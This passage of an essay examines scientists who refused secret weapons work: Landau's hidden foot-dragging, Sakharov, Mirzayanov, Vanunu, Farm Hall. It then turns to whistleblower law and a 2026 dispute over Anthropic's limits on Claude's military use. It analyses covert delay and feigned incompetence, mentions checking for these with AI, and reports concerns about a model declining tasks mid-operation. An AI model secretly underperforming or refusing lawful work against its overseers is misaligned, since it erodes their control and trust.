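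Beria wanted to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin refused, saying, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A commission then condemned Kapitsa's method of producing oxygen for industry, and in August 1946 he lost his post running the oxygen industry and the institute he had founded. He carried on with small experiments at his country house and got the institute back in January 1955, after Stalin had died and Beria had fallen.

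While in disgrace, Kapitsa tried to interest Soviet leaders in the military uses of his research, including energy beams for shooting down aircraft and missiles. But Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's eventual successor, remembered him declining military work. In Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Khrushchev recalls Kapitsa explaining that scientists are like artists and want other people to talk about what they do. He seems to have disliked secrecy more than weapons.

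The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Kapitsa's departure caused no visible delay. Theorists at the institute he had lost did some of the calculations.

### Lev Landau's careful refusals

Lev Landau, who led those theorists, had good reason not to refuse anything openly. In December 1936 he quarrelled with the rector of the university in Kharkov, and seven colleagues and students resigned from their part-time teaching posts to support him. Speakers at a public meeting soon denounced the resignations as a strike against the Soviet system (Physics World, 2002). Landau fled to Moscow. Later in 1937 the police arrested several leading physicists in Kharkov, and the state executed some of them, including Lev Shubnikov, one of the seven who had resigned. The protest may not have caused Shubnikov's death, since the purges also killed many people who had never protested.

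The police arrested Landau in April 1938 over a leaflet attacking Stalin. Kapitsa got him out of prison a year later by telling the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau to explain discoveries Kapitsa had made about liquid helium.

After the war Landau's group worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb. The secret police monitored his opinions through informers and listening devices, and the KGB summarised them for the Communist Party's leadership in *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957). According to this summary, Landau decided in 1952 to do as little as possible. He advised that "every refusal and self-removal from such projects should be done very carefully." In January 1953, during a campaign against Soviet Jews, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish; secret work gave him some influence.

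Stalin died that March. Isaak Khalatnikov, Landau's former student, later recalled Landau saying he was no longer afraid and would stop working on the bomb. Khalatnikov took over the group's work. In March 1955 the minister in charge of nuclear weapons summoned Landau and another physicist, Vitaly Ginzburg, to discuss more secret projects. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him. He persuaded the minister to excuse him, agreed to occasional talks on such matters, and then told an informer there would be none.

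The police record is unusually good evidence of Landau's hidden refusal, because it was made at the time and he was not trying to impress the police. But his motives were mixed. The KGB linked his withdrawal to his wish to travel abroad, which secret work made harder.

By then Landau had already made an important contribution to the calculations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, as Kiselev (2008) showed from official archives in *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*. According to Gennady Gorelik's biography of Andrei Sakharov, quoted in the blog post *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), Landau's group calculated by hand how the first hydrogen bomb would explode, a task similar to one the Americans had postponed until they had computers. The group also noticed that the calculations could become unstable and stop describing anything real. A second group,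 which the government had set up as a backup, denied that the problem existed.

Whatever Landau meant by doing as little as possible, his group reported the instability in the calculations and solved it, and he received the country's highest civilian title. If the group had kept quiet, the bomb's designers might have relied on worthless numbers.

### Andrei Sakharov's removal from secret work

Andrei Sakharov turned down two invitations to join the Soviet bomb project, in 1946 and 1947, because he preferred fundamental physics. "In 1948, I was no longer given a choice," he wrote (quoted on sakharov.space). He then worked willingly, believing the world would be safer if both superpowers had the bomb, and became the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

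Sakharov changed his mind gradually, beginning with concern for the people whom radioactive fallout would kill. In 1962 he tried everything he could think of to stop a test that almost duplicated another, but failed. The following year, officials welcomed his suggestion of a treaty banning atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union signed one with the United States and Britain. Sakharov cannot take all the credit, because the Americans had already proposed something similar. But he could make the suggestion only because officials still listened to him.

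In 1967 Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in defence of imprisoned dissidents. He was demoted and lost nearly half his pay as a result, according to Time's *Sakharov*. He also advised the government to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences, and offered a newspaper article to help persuade American scientists. Officials rejected the advice and judged the article "unsuitable for publication", according to *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, an online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics.

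Sakharov then wrote an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom and let typed copies circulate. The *New York Times* published it in July 1968. His superior told him to stay in Moscow, away from the secret city where he worked. In his memoirs, Sakharov called this "tantamount to being fired". He returned to theoretical physics the following year. The weapons programme had finished its main designs and could continue without him.

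The government removed Sakharov for what he published; he had not resigned over weapons. It punished him much more severely when he moved further into politics. In January 1980, after he protested against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the police seized him and sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed for almost seven years. *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World"* (2015) points out that no court was involved.

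### Vil Mirzayanov and the secret nerve agent

Vil Mirzayanov headed the department that guarded Moscow's main chemical weapons institute against foreign spies. In 1991 he revealed in a newspaper that the institute had been developing new weapons while the government was promising to disarm. He lost his job in February 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). That September he published a second article, which led to his arrest.

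Vil Mirzayanov exposed a secret nerve gas that, according to *Novichok on Trial* (Wise, 1994), was eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal. He spent 12 days in prison in 1992. In January 1994 he refused to attend his closed trial, which he considered a crime against the new Russian constitution, and went back to prison for several weeks. The Iofe Center's biographical entry, *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, reports that the acting prosecutor general dropped the case on 11 March, finding that his actions did not amount to a crime.

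The United States and international human rights groups had protested against Mirzayanov's prosecution, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that President Boris Yeltsin was eager to see it end. Russia was then holding competitive elections, had a fairly free press and wanted good relations with the West, so we can infer little from this case about what would have happened to him under Stalin or even Brezhnev. After his release, Mirzayanov won compensation for his imprisonment. *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*, in The Moscow Times, reported that another court took it away. A human rights activist thought the judges feared that many other people would claim compensation too.

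His disclosure also affected public knowledge of the weapon more than the weapon itself. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add this family of nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. After that attack, Russia's foreign ministry insisted that Novichok had never existed, but Proekt, a Russian investigative news site, noted that the state had once tried Mirzayanov for disclosing secrets about it.

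### Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar

The chemist Hussain al-Shahristani and the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar were among Iraq's leading nuclear scientists in 1979. Al-Shahristani says he resisted when Saddam Hussein's government began to steer their research towards weapons. The police arrested him that December and tortured him for about three weeks. They accused him of links with the Shia opposition, so his refusal to work on weapons was probably not the only reason for his arrest.

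Al-Shahristani's clearest refusal came in 1980, when Saddam's half-brother Barzan, who ran the intelligence service, offered to free him from custody if he would help build a bomb. He spent about eleven years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement, and escaped during the Gulf War in 1991.

Jafar had appealed to the government on his colleague's behalf, and it detained him too, for about twenty months. In June 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The government released Jafar a few months later, and he became the scientific leader of a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb.

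The government lost one scientist by punishing him, but the punishment made refusal look far more dangerous to everyone else. A scientist who weighs the two will refuse only if

aversion to the work > chance of punishment × harm from the punishment

Suppose a scientist rates their aversion to the work at 10 and the harm from prison at 50. If they think refusing carries a 10% chance of prison, the expected harm is 5 and they refuse. If a colleague's imprisonment raises their estimate to 60%, the expected harm is 30 and they agree, even though they find the work just as repugnant.

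Jafar had already been in custody, so he knew what refusal could bring. But fear may not be the only reason he joined. He has maintained that Iraq began its weapons programme in response to the Israeli raid, which gave Iraqi scientists a patriotic reason to take part. His imprisonment and the raid happened so close together that an outsider cannot tell how much each influenced him, and perhaps Jafar could not either.

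Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Losing al-Shahristani may have contributed a little, but the programme's general lack of experience was a much larger problem.

### Chinese engineers and two dams

In 1957 Chinese officials asked about seventy experts to discuss a Soviet design for a dam at Sanmenxia on the Yellow River. Huang Wanli, a hydrologist at Tsinghua University, was one of very few who opposed it. He predicted that mud would settle behind the dam and cause floods upstream. He argued that if the government insisted on building it, engineers should at least leave openings at the base to let the mud through.

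The authorities labelled Huang a rightist, partly because he had also published a satirical story about officials, and he spent years doing manual labour. The dam began to hold back water in 1960. Within two years, mud was filling the reservoir and raising the bed of a tributary, which threatened farmland and the city of Xi'an. Engineers later had to cut through the concrete that plugged the dam's openings. The Party cleared Huang in 1980.

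His successors had more room to disagree. From 1986 the government asked 412 experts, in 14 groups, to assess whether it should build the much larger Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. Nine or ten of them, depending on the count, declined to sign their group's findings over problems such as flood control, cost and ecological damage. None is publicly known to have gone to prison for it. Dai Qing, a journalist who published a book of interviews and essays by critics of the dam, spent ten months in prison after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and the government banned the book.

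The missing signatures had little effect because the assessment did not have to be unanimous. The ministry that wanted the dam organised the study and, with more than 400 signatures, could present the result as the experts' verdict. The dispute probably helped persuade the government, which was also short of money, to postpone the project in spring 1989, but supporters revived it after the crackdown that June.

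In April 1992 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the dam by 1,767 votes to 177. Another 664 delegates abstained and 25 did not vote, so about a third withheld their support, in a legislature that usually approved government proposals almost unanimously. The law required only a majority, and construction began in 1994.

### What the German physicists said after Hiroshima

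Scientists also have a motive to claim refusals that never happened. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most had worked on nuclear fission during the war. When one of them wondered whether there were hidden microphones, the physicist Werner Heisenberg laughed at the idea.

On 6 August 1945, the German nuclear scientists interned at Farm Hall in England heard that the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Later that evening, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that Germany had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission but had not tried to build a bomb, said he did not believe that. Erich Bagge called it absurd for von Weizsäcker to speak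 for all of them.

The suggestion became a popular account of events. Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) contrasted German physicists who had supposedly followed their consciences with Americans who had built the bomb. Jungk later said he had been wrong to believe the German physicists. Max von Laue, who was also at Farm Hall, described in a 1959 letter how the group had developed this version over meals, with von Weizsäcker in the lead. "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view," he wrote.

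Thomas Powers made the most thorough case for deliberate delay in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). His best evidence is a message that a refugee physicist brought to the United States in April 1941 from a colleague in Berlin, who reported that Heisenberg was trying to slow the work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. This is hearsay, but nobody could have invented it after the war to protect a reputation.

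Other evidence suggests that Heisenberg was not trying to discourage work on a German bomb. In February 1942 he told senior officials that a reactor could produce a powerful new explosive, which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted the government to lose interest. His first attempts at Farm Hall to explain the American bomb suggest that he had never properly worked out how much uranium it needed. He also said that in 1942 the scientists would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

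Most historians reject the story that German physicists refused on principle to build a bomb. Mark Walker argues in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that the army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The scientists had given it a reasonably honest estimate of the difficulties. The government therefore never asked them to make an all-out effort, and nobody can know how many would have refused. Some may well have been relieved not to be asked. Heisenberg, Hahn, von Laue and von Weizsäcker publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons in 1957, but by then they lived in a democracy.

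### Delay, feigned incompetence and harmless topics

A scientist who is afraid to refuse openly can work slowly, pretend not to know how to solve a problem, or move to a subject of no military use. When the Soviet government detained Kapitsa in 1934, he wanted to switch to physiology. Officials objected strongly, and Kozhevnikov thinks they may have suspected him of avoiding work that would help industry.

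Quiet refusal protects people because it resembles ordinary failure. Suppose that 5% of the scientists on a project are holding back. They miss a difficult deadline 80% of the time, while honest colleagues miss it 30% of the time. The chance that a scientist who misses the deadline is holding back is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

If the police arrested everyone who missed the deadline, about seven in eight of those arrested would be innocent, and the project would lose many loyal workers. Historians face the same odds, so if one of these scientists later claims to have missed the deadline on purpose, the delay is weak evidence for the claim. Evidence from the time has to show the intention, as the police records do for Landau. It also helps to know that the scientist could have done better, which historians dispute in Heisenberg's case.

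Managers can reduce this ambiguity by giving two teams the same problem. The Soviet bomb project routinely did this, and Kapitsa complained of the waste. A scientist who pretends that a problem is insoluble risks being exposed if the other team solves it. AI probably makes such checks much easier, since a manager can also ask a model to attempt the task.

Colleagues cannot see a hidden refusal, so it cannot prompt them to refuse in turn. The scientist also usually has to keep producing enough work to avoid suspicion.

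### Refusals that left no record

Historians know about Landau's refusal largely because the secret police spied on him and Russia released much of his file in 1991. He neither wrote nor kept letters. A less important physicist might have attracted less surveillance, and many police archives elsewhere are still closed.

This makes the known cases a poor guide to a typical scientist's chances. In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists who refuse, 10 are famous and 90 are unknown. Eight of the famous scientists and 18 of the unknown ones stay out of prison, or 26% overall. If historians later find records of all 10 famous scientists but only five unknown ones, one of whom stayed out of prison, the rate in those records will be nine out of 15, or 60%.

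Records can also miss refusals. A scientist who quietly persuaded a manager to assign the work elsewhere may have left no trace because nothing bad happened. The surviving cases therefore cannot establish how often people refused or how often they went unpunished.

Even a recorded departure can be hard to interpret. A Russian weapons scientist recalls in *A farewell to particles* (2023) that everyone from Landau's school who had worked on the bomb eventually left secret work. But so did several prominent mathematicians from outside the school, and most leading figures in the American project had also left by the early 1960s. Some surely had moral doubts, while others had finished the job and wanted to publish again.

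### Fame, scarcity and foreign attention

Comparisons between these cases are still useful, provided that nobody treats them as a representative sample.

| Scientist | Position at the time | Heaviest penalty | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitsa | Famous at home and abroad | Lost his institute for over eight years | No visible delay |
| Landau | Famous, with rare skills | None known for leaving bomb work | A former student took over |
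| Sakharov | Highly decorated, but little known abroad until 1968 | Removal from secret work, then exile for later protests | None known on weapons |
| Mirzayanov | Little known until his arrest | Lost his job, two spells in prison | Exposed the weapon; controls came much later |
| Al-Shahristani | Senior nuclear scientist | Torture and about eleven years in prison | Continued under Jafar |
| Jafar | Senior and hard to replace | About twenty months in detention | Led it after his release |
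| Huang | Respected professor | Years of manual labour | Built, then altered much as he had advised |
| Three Gorges experts | A small minority of an official panel | None publicly known | Approved without their signatures |

The protection fame gave was clearest when two people did much the same thing. Sakharov lost his job for writing his 1968 essay. A driver from Dushanbe who mailed a copy to a friend got three years in a labour camp, according to Sakharov's memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Sakharov*. The driver had no medals, and few people abroad would have noticed his arrest.

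Scarce skills did more to keep scientists alive than to protect their freedom to refuse work. Kapitsa got Landau released from prison by arguing that Soviet physics needed him, but Landau's talent later made him useful for the bomb. Sakharov was able to turn down the project twice as a promising student, but could no longer refuse once officials wanted him badly enough. In Iraq, the state released Jafar because of his ability, on condition that he use it. A state has a reason to keep a rare expert alive and working, and it can often find threats that leave the expert able to do the job.

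Scientists who stayed in their own country often depended on one powerful person for protection. Stalin kept Beria away from Kapitsa, perhaps to show Beria who was in charge, and could have changed his mind at any time. Scientists under such protection can criticise how a project is run more safely than they can question whether it should exist.

Foreign attention helped most when the government wanted something from the foreigners. Yeltsin needed good relations with the West when his prosecutors were pursuing Mirzayanov. Ernest Rutherford's appeals from Cambridge did not free Kapitsa in the 1930s, when the Soviet Union was cutting its ties with foreign science, although honours from abroad later helped keep up his spirits. Sakharov had won the Nobel Peace Prize by the time the police sent him to Gorky, but the invasion of Afghanistan had already wrecked relations with the West. The Soviet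 leaders therefore had less to lose by exiling him than they would have had a few years before.

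## Secret and military work in democracies

Democracies have secret laboratories too. Their staff can resign, and the state normally has to convict them in court before it can imprison them, so they are much safer than Landau or al-Shahristani was. But an American engineer who moves from commercial to classified work loses the freedom to talk to journalists and much of the protection of employment law, and sometimes is not even told what the project is for.

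### Compartments

Secret projects usually divide the work into compartments, so that each person learns only what their own job requires. This limits what a spy can steal. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thousands of young women watched dials and turned knobs on the machines that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Most of them found out what they had been making only after the bomb fell, when it was too late to object.

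Compartments also slow the work, because people cannot help with problems they have never heard of, so Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded General Groves to let the scientists there discuss the bomb fairly freely with one another. Rotblat was probably better able to judge the project because he worked at Los Alamos rather than Oak Ridge.

A danger that fewer people can see is less likely to be reported. In the earlier example, 200 employees read a risk report and each had a 1% chance of reporting the danger outside, so the chance of at least one outside report was about 87%. If compartments let only 20 people see the danger, that chance falls to 18%. If fear of prison also cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of at least one outside report falls to 2%.

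### Clearances and the case of Robert Oppenheimer

A clearance is official permission to see classified information. The government grants it after investigating a person's finances, foreign contacts and past. Classified jobs require a clearance, so losing it usually means losing the job and any prospect of similar work elsewhere. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for refusing one. An official who wants to get rid of a critic may therefore find it easier to question the person's clearance than to prove misconduct.

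Oppenheimer is the best-known example. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman decided to go ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The last of the charges against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Most of the others concerned his communist friends and relatives, many of whom the army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos.

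A board of three men heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. It had read secret files that his lawyers had no clearance to see. The FBI listened to his conversations with them and passed reports to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against him, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, the day before his contract as an adviser was due to expire, the commission upheld the decision by four votes to one.

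The commission's majority said it based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice about the bomb. It had some evidence, since Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had told security officers a false story about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But he kept his clearance for years afterward and lost it only after making powerful enemies over weapons policy. In 2022, 55 years after his death, US energy secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

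Oppenheimer never faced a criminal charge, and he kept his job running a research institute in Princeton. But the government had removed its most prominent critic of the hydrogen bomb from every secret discussion of it, and other advisers could see that their own advice might have similar consequences.

### Reporting inside the secret system

America's main whistleblower law for federal employees excludes the intelligence agencies. A separate 1998 law lets their employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Urgent concerns include serious breaches of the law and serious problems in running a secret programme, but not differences of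 opinion about policy. Officials could easily describe a researcher's warning about an AI model as a difference of opinion about policy.

The agency head can also block the report. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the report credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. He released it in late September, after the inspector general had told the committees it existed and the press had covered the story. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

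Since 2012 a presidential directive has barred agencies from punishing people for using these channels, including by taking away their clearances. Congress later put much of this into law and extended it to intelligence contractors' staff in 2018. But employees generally have to seek a remedy within the executive branch rather than in court.

Employees of other defence contractors have more legal protection. They may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and they can eventually sue if the company retaliates. Two engineers doing nearly the same work on a military AI model could have quite different rights, depending on whether the Army or the National Security Agency was paying for the work.

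### Secrecy laws without a public-interest defence

All of these channels lead to people who are allowed to see the information. Telling a newspaper is a crime under the Espionage Act of 1917, which sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for each offence of giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to it. A defendant cannot escape conviction by arguing that the public needed to know. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had given newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War, tried to tell a jury in 1973 why he had copied it, and the judge stopped him. The judge later dismissed the case because the government had broken the law while pursuing Ellsberg.

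A public-interest defence would have drawbacks. Someone could misjudge the benefit of a disclosure and get people killed, and prosecutors might have to reveal further secrets in court to prove the harm. As a compromise, Canada lets people who are permanently bound to secrecy use such a defence if they were exposing a crime and had first tried official channels, or had no time to do so because lives were at stake.

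Europe's whistleblower protections also do not cover secret work. The EU's Whistleblower Directive leaves national security to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer could report a poorly tested commercial model to the European AI Office, but if the same company had built the model only for an army, the engineer would have no breach of the Act to report.

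British whistleblower law excludes the staff of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and does not protect anyone whose disclosure is itself a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence, as Britain's highest court confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. Prosecutors sometimes drop cases. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator, leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations diplomats before the Iraq war, and the prosecution dropped her case on the first day of the trial.

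Like British and American secrecy laws, China's has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. The three countries' written laws differ less on this point than the courts and prosecutors who apply them.

### Mordechai Vanunu

Israel has competitive elections and independent courts, but it has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at its nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs, some in an underground plant that extracted plutonium.

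In 1986 Vanunu took the photographs to the *Sunday Times* in London, which asked nuclear physicists to question him. His account implied that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. While the newspaper was still checking the story, an Israeli agent who had befriended him persuaded him to fly with her to Rome. Other agents drugged him there on 30 September and took him to Israel by sea. The newspaper published his story on 5 October.

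A court tried Vanunu behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage, and in 1988 sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has repeatedly renewed orders that stop him from leaving Israel and from talking to foreigners without permission.

Foreign experts found Vanunu's evidence convincing, but Israel kept its weapons and remained officially silent about them. It also punished him far more severely than Russia punished Vil Mirzayanov, who spent weeks in prison for exposing a secret nerve agent. Judicial independence did not protect Vanunu, because Israel's secrecy laws gave judges little reason to acquit someone who had clearly made the disclosures he was charged with.

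### Anthropic's two restrictions

A company can sometimes refuse what its employees are afraid to refuse, because it has lawyers, money and other customers. The most important test of this so far began with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened.

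In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In early March the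 Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch the model off once the Pentagon had it. Google staff raised the same problem when they objected to their company's classified contract. Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if someone at the Pentagon or a contractor had told it. If the use was classified, that person could have gone to prison for disclosing it.

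### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged each label in the court responsible for it, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
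| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the constitution | Did no harm that would justify overturning the decision |
| Result | Label void, wider bans blocked | Label stands |

Lin found that an open disagreement over a contract was nothing like sabotage. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and now argued only that it no longer trusted the company. Its behaviour also contradicted its stated fears. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. The day after the formal decision, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government wanted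 to make a public example of a critic. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The appeals court ruled two to one that the 2018 law reaches further. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the judges noted occasions when Claude's built-in limits had stopped it from doing what government users asked.

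Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

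The courts can both be right about the laws, because the definitions differ, and Katsas said he did not dispute Lin's reading of the law she applied. Their disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile. Part of it may be explained by the fact that Lin was also judging the wider bans, which Trump and Hegseth had announced in openly hostile terms. But if the appeals court is right, the constitution gives a company much more protection for criticising the Pentagon's policy than for declining its terms. Similarly, American law often gives employees more protection for reporting a danger than for refusing to work on it.

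On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

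### Why a military might reject a supplier's limits

The government's argument applies even if Anthropic is not hostile. Commanders plan operations around tools they expect to work, so they need to know in advance how a supplier will interpret any right it has to forbid some uses. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail.

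Two incidents had worried the Pentagon. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials who needed an exception to the restrictions would have to call the company in real time. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But a general might reasonably want to avoid such a conversation during a battle.

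There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, Congress should decide how the military may use AI, and the military should be free to do anything Congress has not forbidden.

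These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. They do not justify Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that he had no legal authority for it. The label that the appeals court upheld falls between these two measures, since it keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that a clean break was simpler than checking how every contractor used the model.

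Anthropic's best reply is that a promise to do only what is "lawful" allows a great deal if the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. Congress could settle that dispute by writing Anthropic's two restrictions into law, and a supplier would then have much less reason to insist on restrictions of its own.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and must periodically renew most of the Act's powers. The Act lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys, including an executive, can face a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers report on their largest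 AI models, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

Nobody knows whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat. Under the regulations, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were established terms and that it had never sold Claude without them. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same product and that a supplier cannot use its terms to defeat the purpose of the Act.

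Much would also depend on what the government ordered. A lawyer could remove the restrictions from the contract in an afternoon, but training a version of Claude that no longer declined certain military tasks would take skilled engineers, and the Act could not make any particular engineer do it. Its power to impose orders expressly excludes "contracts of employment", and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour except as punishment for a crime. Engineers could resign even if their company had to obey. If enough resigned, the company might be unable to fill the order, and prosecutors would struggle to show that its failure was wilful.

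Democracies have sometimes compelled people to do particular work in wartime. From December 1943, Britain chose about one in ten conscripts by lot to work in coal mines instead of in the armed forces, and it jailed some who refused. The United States could conscript AI engineers only if Congress passed a new law, and it has not drafted anyone since 1973.

### Staff in a classified AI project

If the government moved frontier AI into a secret state project, the state would become the employer, so staff would no longer have a separate employer that could refuse work on their behalf. The move would also affect each employee directly.

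A secret project would first select its staff through security clearances. The United States normally grants these only to its own citizens, so many foreign researchers at American AI companies would have to leave the work. Some citizens who had signed protest letters might choose not to apply, which would leave the project with a more willing staff before anyone made threats.

Researchers who stayed on a government project would have fewer people they could warn. The US government can currently classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of a private company's test results. In a government project, nearly all such results could be secret. An engineer who told California's attorney general about a dangerous model, as California's AI law now allows some staff to do, might be committing a federal crime. Outside evaluators such as METR would need security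 clearances too. Federal rules forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but other officials in the same government usually decide whether someone has broken those rules.

Someone like Jacob Coxon could still resign but could say little about why. Employees with access to the most sensitive secrets usually promise to submit anything they write about their work for official review, even after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over all his earnings from it, although the government had not claimed in the case that the book contained classified information.

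A state project would have some advantages for safety. It would not have to impress investors, and inspectors with clearances could examine work that a private company might keep from them. In 1988 Congress created an inspection body for nuclear weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It can inspect the plants and recommend changes, usually in public, but the energy secretary may reject its advice. A similar board for AI would need access to every compartment and the right to interview staff from several of them together, because a danger might become clear only when their knowledge was combined.

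## Borders, visas and defection

An American who quits a secret project can usually still move abroad. The Soviet Union often stopped people who had done secret work from leaving the country because of what they had once known, even decades after the work had ended.

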